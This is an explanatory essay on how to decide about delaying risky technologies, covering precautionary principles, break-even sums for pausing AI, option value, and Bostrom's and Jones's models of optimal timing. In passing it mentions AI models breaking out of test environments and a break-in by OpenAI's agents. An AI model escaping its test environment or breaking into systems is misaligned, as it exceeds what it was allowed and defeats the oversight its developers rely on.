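Steel mainly criticizes Gardiner's conditions for picking out easy cases. If a cheap precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly any sensible rule will favor it, so the conditions give little help with harder choices. The philosopher Greg Bognar argued that treating unknown outcomes as equally likely and then maximizing expected value gives the same answers. In the example, this means setting p at 50 percent, which gives release an expected value of minus $450 billion. The result matches Gardiner's, but the 50 percent is invented, and relying on it treats an unknown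 probability as if it were known, like the odds in a casino game.

Stewart offers a way to use the whole range of estimates. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one reasonable probability, then chooses the one whose lowest expected value is highest. With estimates from 1 to 30 percent, both options pass the first step. The lowest expected value is minus $230 billion for release and $10 billion for fertilizer, so the government keeps the fertilizer. If the estimates ran only from 1 to 5 percent, release would be better at every estimate, and the government would choose it. Other philosophers reverse the steps, first avoiding catastrophe and then maximizing expected value among the remaining options.

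### Steel's two tests

Steel keeps the basic idea of Principle 15, that uncertainty should not be a reason to do nothing about a serious threat. To apply it, people specify how much evidence of what kind of harm calls for which precaution. The precaution should be proportionate to the threat, and Steel gives two tests for this.

The first test is consistency, which a precaution fails if the same sentence that justifies it would also forbid it. Steel's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If every way of filling in the blanks that supports a preventive war also rules it out, precaution can't justify the war. The second test is efficiency, which means people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

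A ban on creating mirror bacteria does well on both consistency and efficiency. It is consistent under this rule: "if there is a credible mechanism by which an activity could cause irreversible harm worldwide, do not carry it out". Adamala and colleagues described such a mechanism for mirror bacteria, and nobody has described one for leaving them unmade. Efficiency favors banning only whole mirror organisms rather than all mirror molecules, provided that the narrower ban gives enough protection. The dispute between Adamala and Ting Zhu over the mirror ribosome is largely about whether it does.

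The consistency test also answers much of Sunstein's objection, because it requires people to judge the dangers of a precaution by the same standard as the danger it is meant to prevent. The test does not determine how much evidence to require. Steel advises choosing a safety target first and then the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent results, but two people with different targets can follow this advice and still disagree.

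### Sunstein's rule for catastrophes

Sunstein supports precaution in some cases. Under his proposed "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", regulators who face potentially catastrophic risks and can't assign probabilities to them may do best to follow maximin. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives two practical reasons for taking special care over catastrophes. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and politicians tend to delay action when its costs are immediate and its benefits come much later.

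In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) later called the rule "a terrible idea" for most regulation, because it is likely to make people worse off, but described four situations in which it is attractive. In three of them, the worst outcomes are likely enough or bad enough that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could support the same choice. Maximin adds something to that analysis only in the fourth, where regulators can't assign probabilities.

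Sunstein's *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* argues that eliminating the worst case can still be a mistake. Doing so may impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits or possible "miracles", or create new dangers that nobody can quantify. Sunstein mentions AI as a field where these problems may arise. Maximin counts only the unlikely disaster, even when a possible benefit, such as a miracle drug, is also too uncertain to quantify.

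### Harms that spread

In 2014 the writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors argued that harms with no possible recovery, which they called ruin, differ in kind from other harms. Expected value works well for a gambler who can lose a little, learn and play again. But a ruined gambler can't play again, so the average over many games doesn't apply to him.

Repeated small chances of ruin add up. If each of n attempts has a probability p of ruin, the chance that at least one of them ends in ruin is:

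1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A one in a thousand chance of ruin each year adds up to about a 63 percent chance over a thousand years. Taleb and his co-authors would therefore apply a strict precautionary principle to harms that can spread through a whole system, and ordinary risk management to harms that stay local. They count a nuclear accident as local, because it damages one region and engineers elsewhere can learn from it. They think harm from genetically modified crops could spread, because living things reproduce and farmers around the world plant the same varieties.

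The distinction between local and spreading harm is sound, and it supports the third step of the search for harms, which singles out anything that multiplies by itself. Applying the distinction to crops is more doubtful. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, by co-author Rupert Read, discusses a ruling in which the Supreme Court of the Philippines used the precautionary principle to act against genetically modified crops. Scientists in the Philippines and the United States called the decision anti-scientific. The court reversed it in 2016 because the field trials had already ended. Farmers have planted such crops on a large scale since 1996 without ecological collapse. Taleb's group would reply that a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters, but the group also has to show how a modified aubergine could credibly lead to global ruin, and the ability to reproduce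 isn't enough, since ordinary aubergines have it too.

Inaction can also expose people to the same risk repeatedly. Suppose natural pandemics carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each year, and a new technology would end that danger but carry a one-time 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin. Over a century, going without the technology would be about ten times as dangerous as using it.

### The case for going ahead by default

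Some writers would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary one. It places a high value on the freedom to innovate, requires people to count the benefits that a restriction would destroy, and favors measures proportionate to the probability and size of a harm. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, defended "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book. He would allow experiments with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and would let people deal with problems as they arise.

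The best argument for this view is that people mostly learn what a technology does by using it, so a rule that requires evidence of safety first can block the only way to get it. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them. A society that prevents these trials also loses the wealth and skills it would need to deal with dangers nobody predicted.

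During a smallpox epidemic in Boston in 1721, the physician Zabdiel Boylston deliberately infected healthy people with material from smallpox sores. Most of the town's doctors objected, for reasons that would satisfy many precautionary rules. The procedure could kill, and the people he inoculated could infect others. About 2 percent of those he inoculated died, compared with about 14 percent of those who caught the disease naturally. Boylston and his allies counted the deaths and published the comparison, which helped persuade doctors elsewhere.

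Defenders of innovation apply the same reasoning to AI, and can point to GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld in 2019 over concerns about misuse that it later found little sign of. They also cite technologies that too much caution may have held back, such as nuclear power. Steel's historical review supports the opposite view, as did Hansen and Tickner's study of false alarms. Most of the regulations that critics called excessive were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Steel thinks delay is the more common error because the people who gain from a product in the short term have more influence than those it may harm later.

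Trial and error, like Collingridge's advice, fails when nobody can undo the first error. It suited Boylston's case because his patients fell ill within days, he could count them, and the town was already losing people to smallpox. More's principle takes the size of a harm into account, and Thierer's makes an exception for serious harm, so neither necessarily permits making a mirror bacterium. They differ from the Wingspread statement mainly in who has to provide the evidence, which matters most when, as is common, nobody has much.

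### Applying the rules to AI

Scientists disagree about whether advanced AI threatens human existence. A legal analysis, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), argues that international law could require precautionary regulation even of disputed threats like this one, and criticizes opponents for using the disagreement as an excuse to ignore the danger. Principle 15 was written to rule out that excuse in cases of environmental damage. If it extends to AI, it supports taking some precaution but does not help a government choose between safety tests and a ban.

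Gardiner's version fits AI less well than it fits mirror bacteria. Probabilities are unreliable in both cases, and many experts consider the danger realistic. But people care a great deal about what AI might bring, including cures for diseases that are killing them now. Stewart illustrates the uncertainty that decision-makers face with the choice between preventing extinction and delaying better lives for millions. People who expect AI to save many lives will say that Gardiner's second condition fails, though someone who thinks no benefit could compensate for extinction can still say that it holds.

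In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh identifies a different difficulty, which is that the verdict depends on whether people judge one decision or a whole series. Suppose the principle applies once the chance of catastrophe reaches 1 percent, and each new model adds 0.1 percentage points or slightly less. No single model comes near the limit, and each brings large benefits, so a company that judges them one at a time will release them all. By Taleb's formula, the total chance passes 1 percent with the eleventh model, even though that model is no more dangerous than the first, and reaches about 9.5 percent after a hundred.

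Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, points out that the principle does not specify which scope is right. She expects politicians to choose a short scope, as they have with climate change. Some risks from AI may also build up across banks, armies and governments as they come to rely on connected systems, without any single release looking dangerous. For these risks, she suggests testing how well whole systems withstand shocks, as central banks have done with commercial banks since the 2008 financial crisis. A limit on total risk, set before the first model in a series, would address the problem of scope more directly, though someone would have to estimate how much risk each model adds.

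Any such limit is hard to apply if nobody can confidently say whether a technology is above or below it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes this problem with a common proposal to take precautions that require little sacrifice once the probability that an AI system is sentient passes a threshold. A developer can partly avoid the problem by using triggers that it can observe. For example, it could tighten security when a model first breaks out of a test environment, without agreeing with anyone on the probability of catastrophe.

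### Which rule fits which state of knowledge

The rules conflict less if each is kept to the circumstances it suits.

| What the people deciding know | A suitable rule |
|---|---|
| They have good records of how often the harm occurs, and can recover from it | Maximize expected value |
| They have only a range of probabilities | Compare expected values across the range. If the best option changes, choose the one whose lowest expected value is highest |
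| They have no usable probabilities, but there is a credible route to catastrophe and an acceptable alternative | Use maximin under Gardiner's conditions |
| There is a credible route to catastrophe whether they act or not | Use Steel's consistency test to reject one-sided precautions, and look for a narrower measure that passes |
| Many small decisions add to the chance of the same irreversible harm | Set a limit on the total before the first decision |
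| Nobody can describe a credible route to serious harm, and mistakes are easy to notice and correct | Go ahead, watch for problems and fix them |

People should agree on which row describes their case, and write down the evidence for it, before arguing about rules. A developer who wants to proceed has a motive to claim that mistakes can be corrected, and an opponent has a motive to claim that no probability is usable, but outsiders can check both claims.

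Mirror bacteria belong in the third row, since chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without them. A company that trains frontier AI makes decisions that fall under several rows. It can add a spreadsheet tool to an existing model under the last row. Deciding whether to train a much more capable model is closer to the fourth and fifth rows, and a good record with spreadsheet tools is very little help in making that decision.

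## Working out what a delay costs and what it buys

People deciding whether to delay a technology have to compare the harm the delay might prevent with the harm it would do, unless they follow maximin, which ignores probabilities. During the delay, everyone goes without the technology's benefits, and some people die whom it would have saved. A developer that waits may also lose its lead to a less careful rival. But safety researchers may use the time to lower the chance of disaster, scientists may learn whether the danger is real, and governments get time to write rules and hire people to enforce them.

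### A break-even sum for people now alive

About 8.2 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. Suppose a technology would end all deaths, but might instead kill everyone on the day of its launch. Let N be the number of people alive, D the number who die each year, and Δp the amount by which a year's wait lowers the chance of disaster. Waiting costs D lives and saves, on average, Δp × N. It saves more than it costs if:

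Δp > D / N = 60 million / 8,200 million ≈ 0.0073

So a year's wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, such as from 10 percent to 9.2 percent. A six-month wait needs to cut it by half as much. The exact break-even point is a little lower, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the disaster anyway. For a year's wait that leaves a 20 percent risk, the break-even point is about 0.6 points.

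A cut of 0.7 points is more demanding when the risk is small. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. If those figures applied to a single launch, a year's work would have to remove about a quarter of the risk on the experts' figure. On the superforecasters' figure, a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the entire risk.

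### Changing the assumptions

The case for haste is strongest for a technology that ends all deaths. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so for a technology that ended only those deaths, the break-even point falls to about 0.12 percentage points. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' figure could then justify a year's wait if it removed a third of the risk. A smaller disaster raises the break-even point. If a technology that could end all deaths risked killing a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, a year's wait would have to cut the risk by about 7 points.

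Counting years of life instead of lives can also change the result, because most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose the people saved would live another 15 years on average, while the average person alive has 40 years left. A one-year delay would then take away 900 million years of life and the disaster 328 billion, so the break-even point would be about 0.27 percentage points. But if the technology also stopped ageing, an 85-year-old would gain as many years as a child, and the break-even point would return to about 0.7.

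These averages hide a conflict of interest between old and young. An 85-year-old has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying within a year, and a healthy 20-year-old less than 0.1 percent. If both cared only about themselves, the older person would oppose a year's delay unless it cut the risk from the technology by about 10 percentage points, while the younger one would accept a delay that cut it by 0.1 percentage points.

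Each additional year of delay usually reduces the risk by less than the year before, because researchers solve the easier problems first. If the risk starts at 10 percent and each year's work removes a fifth of what is left, the first year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and the second by 1.6.

| Year of waiting | Risk at the start | Risk at the end | Cut in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
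| 1 | 10.0% | 8.0% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 8.0% | 6.4% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 5.1% | 1.28 |
| 4 | 5.1% | 4.1% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.3% | 0.82 |
| 6 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 0.66 |

Waiting a fifth year for a technology that would end all deaths is worthwhile, but waiting a sixth is not. If the technology would end only cancer deaths, waiting 13 years is worthwhile.

A rival can cancel the gain from waiting. Suppose a careful developer faces a 10 percent risk now and could lower it to 7 percent in a year, but there is a 30 percent chance that a careless rival will launch first with a version that carries a 15 percent risk. The overall risk after waiting is then 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 15 = 9.4 percent. Waiting cuts the risk by only 0.6 percentage points, instead of 3 with no rival, which is not quite enough to justify the delay.

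### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it makes the technology no safer, because people may find out in the meantime whether it is dangerous. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a planner who compares only building on wild land now with never building on it will undervalue the land in its natural state. Building is irreversible, so a planner who builds now can't use anything learned later. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

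Suppose a new chemical has an 80 percent chance of being harmless, in which case it is worth $100 million. If it is harmful, it will do $300 million of damage and nobody can remove it from the environment. A one-year study would show whether it is harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefit to $90 million.

| Choice | If harmless | If harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $100 million | −$300 million | $20 million |
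| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study for a year, then release only if harmless | $90 million | 0 | $72 million |

Studying the chemical first is worth $52 million more than releasing it immediately, which is what a company would do if it considered only the first two choices. If the study never flagged a harmless chemical but detected only half of the harmful ones, waiting would still be worth $42 million. Waiting would be better than immediate release as long as the study detected more than about 13 percent of harmful chemicals.

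The advantage of waiting disappears if the study can't find anything, since waiting would then be worth only $12 million. It also disappears if the company could withdraw a harmful chemical after a year, after the chemical had done only $30 million of damage. Immediate release would then be worth $74 million, slightly more than waiting for the study.

Expecting to learn more can favor either more caution now or less. In a 2000 paper, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich examined harms that build up with total use, as those from greenhouse gases do. People who expect better information have a reason to hold back now, in case the news is bad, but also a reason to relax, because they can cut back later if they need to. Which reason is stronger depends on their attitudes to risk. The case for holding back is stronger if nobody can reverse what has already been done.

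Option value applies to institutions too. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build up their capacity to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it. A government that waits for a crisis before hiring experts may be too late to regulate effectively, and hiring them early does not commit it to regulating.

### Adopting a technology whose harms emerge slowly

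People rarely learn everything about a technology in one year. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models gradual learning. In the model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may be dangerous, and if it is, a disaster will strike at some unknown time. An industry using it when that happens may be unable to switch back.

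Each year without a disaster is modest evidence that there won't be one. Suppose people initially see a 50 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, they should put the chance that it is dangerous at about 27 percent, and after twenty at about 12 percent.

An industry should switch once its gain this year is greater than its expected loss, which is:

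(chance of a disaster this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (present value of what the industry and society would lose)

Industries therefore switch in order from least to most dangerous. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. This is the best policy even if society is not averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

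Acemoglu and Lensman also found that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. An invented example shows why. An industry produces $100 million a year with the old technology, which improves by 2 percent a year, and would produce $150 million with the new one. If the industry becomes trapped in a disaster, the harm will exceed its output by $75 million a year at first, and will grow as the technology improves. The chance of being trapped is 0.3 percent a year, and society discounts the future at 5 percent a year.

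If the new technology improves by 3 percent a year, the present value of the loss is about $7.1 billion. The expected loss this year is 0.3 percent of that, or $21 million. This is less than the $50 million the industry would gain by switching, so it should switch. If the technology improves by 4.5 percent a year, the present value of the loss rises to $18.3 billion and the expected loss to $55 million. This is more than the gain, so the industry should wait. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up very little of them. Faster improvement can still justify quicker adoption early on, because it widens the advantage over the old technology.

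In the model, companies switch to the new technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each industry. If that is impractical, it could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, found that liability for harm often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. Liability is less useful for a disaster so large that nobody could pay for the damage.

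The results depend on the assumption that people learn equally fast no matter how many industries use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, as Aaron Wildavsky thought, they learn less by waiting, and small trials become more valuable. The model also covers the use of a technology but not its development, so slower adoption by industry would not have prevented the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

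### How much risk faster growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for getting richer. In the simpler of two models in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as:

(value of a year of life) / (a year's consumption) < (growth rate) / (yearly risk)

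For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10. The left side is smaller, so it makes sense to start using AI. As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them, and they should stop when the left side reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), a measure of how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling people's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing. They should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, there is a limit to the wellbeing that money can buy. They should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent,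 the right side falls to 5 and they should not use AI at all, for either value of γ.

In Jones's other model, people take the whole risk at once, when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction they should accept. The model assumes that without AI, growth is 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
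|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10 percent a year and half as many deaths | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer life justifies a large one. People who are already well off gain little from more money, while extra years of life make up directly for the years they might lose.

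This gives a reason to ask what benefit a delay would postpone. Faster growth alone is a weak argument for accepting a risk of extinction, at least in rich countries. It is a stronger argument in poor countries, where people gain more from extra income. Medical progress is a much stronger argument, if AI would bring it sooner.

Jones acknowledges that he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent. He also left out safety research, so people in his models can use AI or not use it, but can't wait for a safer version. Houlden (2024) extended the work to cover pauses. Calculations about delay can also suffer from argument failure. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses, and said that the corrected version showed some pauses to be worthwhile.

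### Future generations and people now alive

Nick Bostrom has written two papers on delay that seem to support opposite conclusions. In the earlier one, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that an advanced civilization could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe. Every year of delay wastes some of that potential, but the resources will last for billions of years. If they last for one billion, a delay of 10 million years wastes only 1 percent of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a wait of about 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed.

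In a later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counts only people alive now. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and he assumes that it could stop ageing. He estimates that people would live 40 more years on average without it, and about 1,400 years if their chance of dying stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy unless the chance that everyone dies is above 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

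That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, m the yearly death rate before launch and n the rate afterward. The wait that gives people the most years of life is:

(1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) / (m − n)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the answer is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives some of his results.

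| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The waits are longest when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. If it hardly falls, people gain little by waiting, and if it falls very fast, they don't need to wait long.

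The death rate in this model is too high for judging short delays. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m, at 2.5 percent because that gives an average of 40 more years of life, but only about 0.7 percent of people die each year. Most of the deaths in his average will happen decades from now, when today's young people are old. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best wait of 8 months. If m is 0.73 percent instead, the best wait is about 12 years. That is somewhat too long, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but even at 1 percent a year the best wait is more than eight years.

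The wait becomes longer still if the aim is the survival of humanity. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the other dangers that could destroy humanity in the meantime. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the drop in AI risk is larger than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. The next table applies each way of counting to the same technology, with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year.

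| What the sum counts | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive, with 2.5 percent dying each year | 8 months |
| Years of life for people now alive, with 0.73 percent dying each year | About 12 years |
| Humanity's survival, if other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it each year | About 29 years |
| Humanity's potential over a billion years, with no other dangers | About 160 years |

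Bostrom's two papers are therefore consistent. They differ in whether they count people who have not been born. If those people count, the deaths during a delay are still a loss, but a small one compared with the number of people who could live later.

Counting future people does not always favor caution, however. Jones found that if AI halved the death rate, a society that hardly discounted the future should accept a risk of extinction of up to about 90 percent, because all later generations would also live longer and, in his model, the population would grow faster. But this again assumes that people must use AI now or never. If they could have the same medical progress ten years later at a lower risk, later generations would lose very little by waiting. Other dangers can also make delay harmful to future people. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth might help humanity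 get through a dangerous period sooner, since richer societies can spend more on safety.

Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) mostly attack it for leaving out future people. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Several commenters objected that people now alive do care about what happens after they die. One of them calculated that if people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for later generations, they should wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

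Bostrom replied that working out what follows from a single moral view is useful, and he states in the paper that it does not support any particular policy. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but he also compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Surgery endangers only the patient, who can refuse it, whereas launching superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who would rather live an ordinary lifespan than take the risk.

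In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom assumes that researchers will make much faster progress once they have a finished system to study. He therefore favors moving quickly until that point and then pausing before wide release: "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause is often about four or 16 months, but these lengths mostly reflect his assumptions, because they are the points at which he assumes progress slows down. The reason for pausing late is more convincing than the lengths, provided the finished system can't do serious harm while researchers are testing it.

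He also considers what happens if researchers run safety tests during the pause and launch only when the results are good enough. Testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. People do better on average in both because they can act on what they learn. This is another example of option value, and a reason to decide in advance how to respond to test results rather than fix a launch date.

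### Inputs that nobody can measure

Small changes in people's preferences can move the best launch date by decades, and no experiment could show which preferences are correct. Suppose launching now carries a 50 percent risk and safety work removes 1 percent of that risk each year. In Bostrom's basic model, people should launch at once. If they value each later year of life 3 percent less than the one before, they should wait 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, they should again launch at once. If extra years also become less valuable to them as they accumulate, they should wait about four years.

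Some of the other inputs are factual but unknown. The most important is how much a year of safety work lowers the risk. Engineers can count how often a model breaks out of a test environment, but they can't yet convert that into a chance of extinction. The benefits are also uncertain. AI might cure most diseases within a few years of its launch, or it might design drugs that then spend a decade in clinical trials. Delaying AI postpones a cure only if the lack of AI is what holds it up. The benefits may also reach only some people, whereas Bostrom's formula gives 1,400 years to everyone who survives the launch.

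The break-even calculation is still useful without these figures, because people can work backward from it. Supporters of a year's delay can explain what researchers would do with the time and why that work should remove at least 0.7 percentage points of risk. Dario Amodei has also raised the question of how the time would be used. Opponents can say which deaths the technology would prevent, and how soon. If it would prevent 6 million deaths a year instead of 60 million, the delay has to remove only 0.07 percentage points.

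## Testing the claim that someone else will build it

If someone else would build a technology just as soon, a developer that stops work on it gives up its own benefits and makes nobody safer. In US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes both men and traces Blumenthal's conclusion to a belief that nobody can stop the technology.

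People who make the inevitability argument may mean any of four things:

1. Technology follows its own course, and nobody really chooses it.
2. People will eventually build everything that can be built.
3. If a careful developer stops, a worse one will get there first.
4. Nobody can check whether rivals have stopped, so no agreement will last.

### Whether technology follows its own course

The sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern societies adopt the most efficient method almost automatically. The economist Robert Heilbroner took a milder view in "Do Machines Make History?" (1967). He thought inventions arrive in a rough order because each needs knowledge and materials that earlier ones supply, and he noted that several people often make the same invention at about the same time. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed 148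 such cases in 1922. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable once the ingredients exist and several people are working on the problem. If Bell had given up, someone would still have built a telephone. But Bell and Gray were both trying to build one, so their case isn't evidence of what would have happened if neither had tried or a government had forbidden both. Heilbroner himself thought technology drives events most strongly in societies that have unleashed it but have hardly begun to build institutions to control it.

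Some inventions also came surprisingly late. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The flying shuttle, which carries thread across a loom, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about 5,000 years. England went without mechanized sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

In a 2024 essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman presented AI as the result of thousands of years of accumulated progress. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects that this kind of history leaves out the people who bet that a particular method would work and spent money on it.

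### Why "eventually" does not mean "now"

Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is a more careful version of this claim. It holds that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture does not cover a world where those efforts have stopped, and it gives no dates.

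Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone builds a technology. The formula Taleb used for repeated risks of ruin gives an 88 percent chance that someone builds it within 20 years. If restraint lowers the yearly chance to 2 percent, the 20-year chance falls to 33 percent, and the average wait rises from 10 years to 50. In both cases someone is practically certain to build it eventually. A person can therefore accept the conjecture completely and still think that a ban would delay the technology by 40 years on average.

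The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as when they arrive. Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. If people are going to make both a new germ and its vaccine, they are better off making the vaccine first.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have known beforehand that making one would be harder.

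According to the hypothesis, continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this as a condition in which states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals, no institution can reliably solve problems between states, and some people would do harm if they could. He thought a general halt to invention was neither practical nor desirable, and considered much stronger policing and global governance instead. He acknowledged that the surveillance this might require could support a lasting tyranny. The hypothesis complicates the use of the inevitability argument to justify speed, because if people will build everything, they will also build any black balls, which is a reason to create the means of restraint before anyone needs them.

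### What changes when one developer withdraws

The claim that a worse developer would go first is about the counterfactual effect of one developer's withdrawal. In American debates about AI, the worse developer is usually Chinese, but the arithmetic is the same for any rival. Suppose three companies are trying to build a technology that could cause a disaster.

| Company | Chance of being first | Risk of disaster if it is first |
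|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30% | 5% |
| Average | 50% | 10% |
| Careless | 20% | 20% |

The total risk is 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.5 percent. If the careful company withdraws and the others divide its chance of winning in proportion to their own, the total rises to 12.9 percent. On these numbers, the careful company is right that leaving would increase the risk.

However, the calculation assumes nothing else changes. With one fewer rival, the remaining companies may take more care. If each cut its risk by a fifth, the total would be 10.3 percent, slightly lower than before the careful company left. Its departure may also prompt another company to leave, and it may slow the others down if they had been copying its methods or competing with it for investors.

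A company's withdrawal raises the risk only if the company is safer than the average of those that would replace it. In this example, that is true of the careful and average companies but not of the careless one, whose departure would lower the risk to 8.1 percent. The careless company may sincerely believe that it is the careful one, so outsiders should ask for evidence that a company is safer than its rivals before accepting the excuse that someone else will build it. The calculation also covers only one company leaving. If all three agreed to stop, nobody would be left to cause the disaster for as long as they kept to the agreement.

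### "It makes no difference if I do it"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. Someone who looks only at consequences would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this advice ignores George's integrity, because people are responsible for their own actions in a way they are not for the actions of others.

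Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, took a different approach in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He had little sympathy for people who refuse to take part only to keep themselves free of guilt. But he distinguished the excuse that someone else would do the same thing from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To challenge the second excuse, he imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. The first time, each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a share of a harm counts even if nobody could notice it by itself.

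His argument applies to an engineer who thinks her work raises the danger by too little to matter, or to a company that says the same about one more model. It does not apply to a developer whom someone else would fully replace. Whether that would happen is mostly a factual question, and full replacement is rare. When a company with unusual talent or money refuses to build something, the gap takes time to fill, and other people see that refusing is possible.

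### How rivals cut corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

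A win is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an e of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, while one with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

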